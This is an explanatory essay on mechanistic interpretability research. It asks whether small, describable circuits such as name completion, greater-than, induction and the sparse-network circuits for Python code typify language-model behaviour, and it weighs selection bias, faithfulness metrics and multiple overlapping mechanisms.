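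They tested this on six modular operations, shortest distances in six kinds of graph, and comparisons such as whether one person is older than another. They measured how far a network was from respecting a symmetry by comparing the probabilities it gave for related inputs, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Across 20 training runs per task, a network reached perfect accuracy on unseen cases once the difference between these probabilities fell below a certain level, although the boundary wasn't perfectly sharp.

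This is weaker evidence for a cause than it may seem, because a network that answers every sum correctly must give the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. The difference therefore has to be small by the time the network has learned the task. Their finding that networks generalise sooner when training encourages the right symmetry is better evidence.

Symmetry explains the modular-addition circuit well. Adding 1 to either number always moves the answer one step further, including from 112 back to 0, and a circle with equal steps has the same property. The induction circuit also has a symmetry, because its rule is the same whichever tokens A and B are. Muşat and colleagues used this kind of symmetry in their proof. The symmetry holds only roughly in ordinary text, because some tokens are more common than others and some pairs often occur together.

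Greater-than fits this explanation least well. The relevant symmetry for comparisons is transitivity: if 50 is greater than 32 and 32 is greater than 10, 50 is greater than 10. Hwang and Park's networks learned this from individual comparisons and arranged the compared items in order. GPT-2 small's vectors for start years are also in order, but Hanna and colleagues found little evidence that the model relies on that order. The model also can't reverse the comparison when a sentence calls for a smaller number, though we would expect it to be able to if it had learned a general ordering of numbers.

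## Whether most behaviour is implemented this way

These three circuits aren't a random sample of what networks do, so we can't use them to estimate what share of a network's behaviour comes from small mechanisms. Researchers mostly chose tasks that looked easy to analyse, and they are more likely to publish a search if it finds a clear explanation.

### The selection argument

Wang and colleagues say they chose to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name partly because the task "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task because its answer is a single token, its prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier work allows comparison. These are sensible reasons, but a task that meets all of them is more likely than most to have a circuit people can describe.

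Because researchers keep returning to familiar tasks, papers about circuits far outnumber the behaviours they cover, which also makes the evidence look broader than it is. For example, *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 datasets to study circuits in larger models, including name completion, greater-than and induction.

Selection can strongly affect how common small circuits appear to be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the tasks researchers choose have a small circuit, and that researchers publish 90% of their successes and 20% of their failures. Then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, of the published tasks have small circuits. That share would be the same whether small circuits handled 5% or 60% of everything the model does, as long as researchers kept choosing the same kind of task.

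The published cases are therefore no guide to whether small circuits are common or rare.

Induction heads are a partial exception. Elhage and colleagues analysed a whole network rather than starting from a task, and found that induction was the main thing its two layers did together. But they still selected by architecture, since they chose a network with no MLPs.

"Most behaviour" is also ambiguous. It could be measured by the number of tasks, by the number of tokens a model predicts in ordinary text, or by how much each mechanism reduces the loss. Induction heads would account for a much larger share of tokens than of tasks, because names and phrases often repeat in ordinary text. A circuit that handles only date ranges would account for very few tokens.

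### Reuse of parts

There is still a reasonable case that these circuits are typical. If a model builds its behaviours from a limited set of general-purpose parts, understanding one part helps explain many behaviours. A complicated behaviour might then be a long chain of simple steps like these three circuits.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo and colleagues, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks that look different. One is name completion. In the other, the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. In both, the model has to pick one item from several and ignore the rest. The two circuits used largely the same process and shared about 78% of their attention heads. Merullo and colleagues also reproduced the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at that model had been less encouraging,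 because some of the heads that directly affected its answer didn't attend to the names.

Models can also reuse a circuit when the same task is worded differently. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts for name completion and found that the model used the same circuit with additional input edges. The greater-than circuit behaved similarly when Hanna and colleagues replaced the sentence about a war with a list of years. The 2026 paper warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in an untested setting.

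However, two circuits can share heads and MLPs without sharing a computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in several models. In the Gemma-2 models, the circuits that the gradient-based search EAP-IG found for any two tasks shared between 62% and 100% of the parts that appeared in either one. The circuits for name completion and for evaluating logical expressions were identical. A model can hardly evaluate "true and false" by the same steps it uses to find the name "Mary", so these circuits must be too coarse to show what their parts do. When the circuits consisted of individual neurons instead, the average overlap was at most 12%.

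Some of the shared parts may do work that every task needs, such as reading the input tokens. So the 78% overlap is good evidence of reuse mainly because Merullo and colleagues also examined what the heads do. Llama-3.1-8B uses 28 neurons for both ordinary sums and questions about months. This is stronger evidence, because the overlap is among single neurons and researchers could swap the result from one kind of question into the other.

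The second half of the argument, that complicated behaviour consists of many simple circuits, is harder to test because a search returns one circuit for any set of prompts, even if the model handles them in several ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) showed this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal parts. In GPT-2, a circuit for continuing sequences scored −0.47 on name completion, where 0 is the score of a fully corrupted model. A circuit found on the mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Across ten pairs of tasks in three models, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while 13 of the 20 single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in their pair.

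Nobody could tell from the mixed circuit and its scores alone that it contained two mechanisms. A large, messy circuit for some everyday behaviour could likewise be several small ones that the search has merged. The optimistic view could therefore still be right, but a good score for a small circuit doesn't prove that the model has a single method.

### Name completion, a less tidy case

Name completion is a good test of that view because its rule is so simple. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one lists the names, discards the one that occurs twice and gives the other. Linguists call the person who receives something the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads in their circuit into seven groups:

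| Group | Main heads | Position where it works | Attends mostly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | label "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | 2 | second "John" | "went" | give the same signal by another route |
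| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | varies | copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

(The S stands for the subject, John. Three weaker heads make up the total.)

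Recognising a familiar kind of head doesn't always reveal its role in a circuit. The induction heads in this circuit attend to "went", as induction heads normally do, but the model doesn't need to predict "went". The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with their output on other sentences. If the repeated name had first occurred at a different position in those sentences, the gap between the two names' logits fell almost as much as it did after patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. If only the name was different, the gap fell by less than 8% of that amount.

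The backup name movers make it hard to say which parts of the model belong to the mechanism. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, but they didn't test this. They also guess that the negative name movers limit the model's confidence when it might be wrong.

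The explanation leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them did little damage, except in the first layer, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 logits of the full model's gap of 3.56, while the published circuit was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the simpler one did much worse when they removed random sets of heads from both the circuit and the model. A researcher who checked only faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit matches the full model's gap, would have published a simpler mechanism than the one GPT-2 small has. Selection can therefore affect the explanation as well as the choice of task.

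Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict correctly when the model would make mistakes on new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary's day before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

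### Why 87% isn't a fixed property of the circuit

Miller and colleagues tested the name-completion circuit again and found that its faithfulness score of 87% depended on several choices that look like technical details:

- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing outputs with those from one other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
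- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit says a head is inactive, also gave lower scores.
- The score rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the average, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is about particular connections at particular positions, so ablating edges at specific positions matches it best. With that method, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning. The circuit includes two negative heads, which work against the right answer, but it may lack other parts that do the same, which would explain the high score.

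The score also depends on whether researchers average the gaps before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the gap between the names on two sentences is 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. The average gaps are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 138%. A sentence's percentage can be enormous when the full model's gap is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Even without these outliers, the circuit often failed to match the model on individual sentences, though it matched reasonably well on average.

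Better measurement would not entirely remove this dependence. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from a written program, so the function of each part is known. In one of them, the only useful information a certain edge carries is the positions of the tokens. Setting the edge's signal to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, but replacing it with the signal from another input leaves the positions intact and does no harm. So the edge belongs to the circuit under the first method but not the second, and neither answer is wrong. For name completion, the equivalent choice is whether to count predicting that a name should come next as part of finding the right name.

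Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including those on name completion and greater-than, and found that no two were the same. This complicates any estimate of how common faithful circuits are, because a count of published circuits that score above, say, 85% would combine scores measured in seven different ways.

### How much researchers can explain

A fairer estimate would come from trying one method on many prompts and reporting how often it works. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic come closest to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they say their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

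To make an attribution graph, researchers replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones on a single prompt. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) notes that a graph begins with millions of these connections, and researchers discard all but the most important. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

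One of the successful graphs explains a much more complicated behaviour than completing a date range. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asks which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "visual disturbances". In the graph, features for her symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activate features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model switched to "decreased appetite", which fits a rival diagnosis whose features were also active. So the model reached its answer through a diagnosis that the prompt never names.

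The researchers chose the prompts, each graph covers only one of them, and whether an insight is satisfying is a matter of judgement, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of Haiku's behaviour is simple. The failures are just as ambiguous, because they can come from the method instead of the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the original graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Any behaviour that depends mainly on choosing the right earlier token, as induction does, would therefore look unexplained even if it were simple.

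Other methods cover less or produce much larger circuits. According to Gao and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, but needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. A person can't follow a circuit that large, even if it is faithful.

### What the figure of 80% measures

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that their best circuit for arithmetic in a language model contained nearly 80% of the components they considered. This percentage does not measure how much of the model does arithmetic.

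They trained an existing model further on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer general science questions. They ranked the model's weight matrices by importance to arithmetic before training, then trained only the highest-ranked ones and froze the rest. They tried training sets of matrices of nine sizes, from 500 to 4,000, and report the best results at 3,000 to 3,500. So the 80% is the share of matrices that was best to train. Training a matrix can help even if it did no arithmetic beforehand, and a frozen matrix still takes part in the computation.

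The evidence for an optimum is also weak. Arithmetic accuracy was between 71% and 76% at all nine sizes, and between 72% and 75% when Chen and colleagues chose the same number of matrices at random. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer of Llama-3-8B are enough for most of its arithmetic.

More relevantly, the same study found that the connections that mattered for a task shifted considerably during training when all the weights could change. The shift was larger in the attention heads than in the MLPs, and it happened even on examples the model already got right. A circuit therefore describes how one set of weights produces a behaviour, and the model may use a different circuit for it after more training.

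### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on Python code in a way that encourages small circuits, instead of searching for such circuits in ordinary networks. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

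They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other small parts that kept the loss below a target when they fixed every other part at its average value. An edge in these circuits is a single non-zero weight, a much finer unit than the edges between whole heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. Among networks with the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse networks than in dense ones, where almost all the weights are non-zero.

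The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP fires for either kind of quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the network predicts. Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the network does the task.

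A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that a long list should cause errors by diluting the average, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability.

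In a third task, the network has to track whether a variable called "current" contains a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head finds that place by matching the name and copies the type from there. This arrangement is similar to an induction head, which is some evidence that networks reuse it for tasks other than repeating text.

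The selection argument also applies here. Gao and colleagues chose the tasks by hand, and they studied these three circuits in detail because the circuits looked simple. Even so, the bracket explanation leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. With a fixed total number of weights, making a network sparser makes its predictions worse. Larger networks improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect this kind of network ever to match the most capable models.

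### Hidden in ordinary models or created by training

These results could mean that ordinary networks contain similar small circuits that are hard to see. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network imitates a much larger sparse one by using each neuron for many purposes. If so, sparse training would just separate circuits that dense networks already contain. But sparse training might instead lead the network to different solutions.

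We can't use the factor of 16 to decide between these possibilities, because it compares networks that Gao and colleagues trained separately. It does show that a network can reach a given level of prediction with small circuits for simple tasks, so that level doesn't require large ones.

Gao and colleagues linked the two kinds of network by training a sparse network alongside a dense one that was already trained, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change and applied it to the dense network, that network became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

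This shows that the dense network has a usable direction for the type of quotation mark. It doesn't show that the dense network connects its parts in the same way as the sparse one, since two different circuits could both use such a direction. The training also rewarded the sparse network for matching the dense one, so we should expect some agreement. The results cover two tasks in a four-layer network, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

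*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the idea that how a network is trained makes a large difference to how easily people can understand it. The paper tests whether a person can explain what a single weight does. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks pass, far more than in dense networks such as a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. But a dense network might still be simple in terms of some combination of weights that nobody has identified.

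The evidence that training can create small circuits is much stronger than the evidence that ordinary networks contain hidden ones. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would be worse for the whole field.

### Many partial mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann, two philosophers, argue that looking for the one circuit behind a behaviour is often a mistake. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes on a shared table. The table is the residual stream, and each day's jurors are the heads and MLPs of one layer. Some jurors reason well and others rely on superficial cues, but all their notes contribute to one verdict. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony.

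A network can use several mechanisms for one behaviour in two ways. Each mechanism may be too weak to produce the answer alone, like the rough estimate and the last digit that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines to add 36 and 59, or each may be able to produce it alone, like the name movers and their backups. The architecture allows both because every part adds its output to the same stream, so no central part has to combine them.

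*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives evidence that a model can have several circuits that are each sufficient for the same task. It describes repeated searches in GPT-2 for a small circuit that could do a given task, with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier searches. Across 20 searches, this method found several circuits with little overlap. Three edges at first seemed essential, but when the search excluded any one of them, it found a circuit that worked without it.

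Mechanisms can also conflict. Queloz and Beckmann describe work on syllogisms such as "All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. All apples are fruits." Researchers found a circuit that evaluates the logical form correctly. But the model is less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible, because other mechanisms respond to the content and override the circuit. Rai and colleagues similarly found that models fail to balance brackets when unreliable mechanisms outweigh reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

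If models usually work this way, a researcher could describe a small circuit correctly and still not know what the model will do, because that would also depend on which other mechanisms were active and how strongly.

The best reply is that circuits with different parts can carry out the same method. In Yip and colleagues' modular-addition network, about 116 neurons at one frequency jointly estimate an area. Taking every second neuron around the circle would divide them into two groups of 58. Each group would give a rougher estimate of the same area, which might be enough for most sums, so a search for circuits could return either group. The groups would share no neurons, but it would be strange to say that the network had two ways of adding.

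*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some experimental support for this reply. It searched five models for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, using nouns of low, medium and high frequency. The circuits for different frequencies had different edges, but circuits from repeated searches at a single frequency differed about as much. Most of the variation therefore came from the search itself and isn't evidence that the models treat rare and common nouns differently.

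The theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* is also compatible with this. It shows that two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful if their contributions to the output match closely, given some assumptions about how those contributions add up. But the theorem assumes that the contributions match. It doesn't show how often such matches occur in models, or whether the two circuits use different methods.

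A search that penalises the edges of known circuits may find backup circuits that can do the task but contribute little in the intact model. The backup name movers, for example, copy the right name mainly when the usual heads are missing. A circuit counts as one of several mechanisms at work only if it also affects the answer when nothing else has been removed.

The reply doesn't cover cases where mechanisms conflict. A mechanism that evaluates logical form and one that responds to plausible content give different answers to the same syllogism, so they can't be two halves of one method. Each mechanism might still be small and easy to describe, and the bracket experiment suggests that researchers can sometimes separate the good ones from the bad. But researchers would also have to explain what determines how much each mechanism affects the model's answer to a particular prompt, which descriptions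 of the individual circuits leave out.
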